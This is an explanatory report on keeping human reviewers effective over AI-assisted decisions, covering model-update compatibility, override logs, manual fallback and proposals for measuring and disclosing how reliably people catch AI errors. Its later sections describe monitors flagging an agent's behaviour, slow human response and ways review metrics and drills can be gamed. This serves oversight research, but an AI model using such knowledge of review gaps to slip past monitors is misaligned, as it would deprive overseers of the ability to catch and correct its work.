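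After the 75th object, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the new version failed only on some of the objects that the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares, and these players' results improved. For another group, the new version also made mistakes on objects that the old one had got right. These players did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

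In the worst case, an update could cut a player's earnings from 3.2 cents per object to 0.2 cents. A player who knows all of the old version's failures accepts only its correct answers and earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents. If the new version's failures all fall among the objects for which she trusted the old one, and she keeps accepting answers for the same objects, she earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. Players in the experiment did adapt, but they saw the result of every decision immediately, which caseworkers do not.

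Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

An update's compatibility score is one minus its rate of negative flips, cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The researchers simulated updates for models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The new versions were all better at ranking cases by risk, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The old versions were trained on only 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, which is probably a bigger change than most real updates. Penalizing new errors during training made the updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy.

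Even a high score can hide a problem if the new errors are all of one kind. Suppose the benefits office's supplier corrects the handling of four-weekly wages, but the new version misreads childcare costs. In 1,000 claims, the results might be:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on four-weekly wages (caught) | 30 (27) | 0 |
| Errors on childcare costs (caught) | 0 | 25 (5) |
| Other errors (caught) | 19 (8) | 19 (8) |
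| All errors | 49 | 44 |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 14 | 31 |

The new version makes fewer errors and has a compatibility score of 97%, but more than twice as many wrong decisions are issued. Caseworkers may also keep "correcting" four-weekly wages that the model now gets right.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying difficulty "update opacity", meaning users' inability to understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. He points out that when two versions disagree, the later one is not necessarily right. Copies of one model can also start to behave differently if each site updates its own with local data, so a doctor who moves to another hospital may expect the wrong behaviour from the copy there. Hatherley considers several remedies, including regular reports on the model and more compatible updates, and finds risks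 or limits in all of them.

According to *Update Opacity* (2026), redesigned screens and changed oversight procedures can also leave users relying on what they learned about an earlier system. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that users often keep trusting a model after an update has made it worse. Other research it cites found that simply telling users about an update can help restore their trust after a failure, but a caseworker who trusts the model again still needs to know about the childcare costs.

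Sometimes nobody tells the organisation about an update either. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the version in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. An office should require its supplier to announce updates in advance, and run the saved cases every week in case the supplier forgets. When a new version arrives, it can run both versions on several hundred closed claims and sort the differences by type. Staff then need a short list of what has improved and got worse, practice on the new errors, and a drill within the first few weeks. Trainers should withdraw the old four-weekly wage exercise, which would now teach people to reject correct output.

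### Override logs and working without the model

The ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, and this log can reveal new faults between drills. Zeltser points out that many records show only what the employee did, so an investigator cannot tell that an AI tool suggested it. A useful entry therefore contains the model's version and output, the reviewer's decision, and the fact or document that supports it. If 15 entries in a week mention childcare costs, for example, the office has found a new fault.

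But the log contains only disagreements. A month without entries about childcare could mean that the model handles childcare claims well or that everyone is accepting its mistakes. The office needs drills and random checks of accepted claims to find out which. It should also check a sample of the overrides, because reviewers make mistakes too. The ICO warns that these mistakes can introduce errors into the AI system, and asks for a way to review or reverse decisions, for example if a reviewer has been acting improperly.

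The ICO also expects organisations to write a test plan that sets the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate, and to report the results to senior management. Its optional measures include a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that calls the system's competence into question, and an agreed "stand in" time during which the fallback operates while developers repair the system. An organisation could also switch to manual work, or to automatic processing followed by a manual check.

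An office should work out beforehand whether it can cope with handling claims by hand if it has to stop using the model. With the model, 40 caseworkers handle 1,600 claims a day. If a claim takes 30 minutes by hand, they can handle only 560 in a seven-hour day and will be 5,200 behind after five days. The office has to decide in advance which claims come first, such as those from people about to lose their homes. An occasional day without the model would test the plan and let staff practise skills they otherwise seldom use.

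### Disclosing how well reviewers do

Organisations usually keep such results to themselves. Two proposals from 2026 would have AI companies measure how reliably people check the work of AI systems that help with their research, and share at least some of the results outside the company.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a retrospective check of real work. A company would randomly sample AI-generated output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record whether and how a person had reviewed it, what defects it contained, and how serious they were. It would also record whether someone found each defect during review, after review but before the item went into use, or only once it was in use.

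This method uses real errors, but it counts only those that are eventually found. If reviewers find 30 defects and another 15 appear later, the reviewers seem to have caught 67%. If 15 more remain hidden, the true figure is 50%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some defects get past every check. They also expect companies to disagree about what counts as a defect or a review, which would make the companies' figures hard to compare. They consider the results fairly sensitive, because poor ones could raise safety concerns. They leave this measure off their list of promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments.

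The planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues propose avoid the problem of hidden defects because their total is known. Companies would report the share of planted flaws that nobody caught, either confidentially to the government, publicly in their safety reports, or both, and independent assessors would examine the figures. Companies currently have little to disclose. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

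The same proposal includes measuring how long people take to act. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A reviewer who recognises a problem at once may still act too slowly to prevent harm. A sudden increase in warnings would lengthen the delay. At Anthropic's reported rate of about 50 reviews a week, 5,000 warnings would take almost two years to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could probably work faster in an emergency.

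### How the cycle breaks down

Staff may learn to recognise the drills. If the bank always uses an income error and runs its drill in March, reviewers will check incomes carefully every March. The catch rate in drills will rise, but real errors will still get through. To test for this, the bank can have experts check a random sample of accepted applications. If the catch rate rises from 60% to 90% over a year but the experts find as many errors as before, reviewers have probably learned to spot the drill. The bank then needs new files, new types of error and a less regular timetable.

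Targets can do similar damage. If a manager's bonus depends on the catch rate, the easiest way to earn it is to encourage staff to challenge everything. An AI company that had to publish the share of planted flaws it missed could improve the figure by planting obvious flaws or having reviewers reject far more work. The published result should therefore include the false-challenge rate and examples of the flaws, and someone outside the company should choose some of them.

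The most common failure may be that nobody with a budget has to respond to the findings. A course costs less than new software or a smaller caseload, so findings tend to go to the training department whatever their cause. Reporting to senior management does not prevent this if managers can acknowledge the report without acting on it. Each finding needs a named budget holder who must, by a deadline, pay for the change, stop using the model for the affected cases, or accept the risk in writing and set a date to reconsider it. If the same error appears in three drills in a row and the only recorded response each time is more training, the next repeat test should wait until the budget holder has chosen one of these options.
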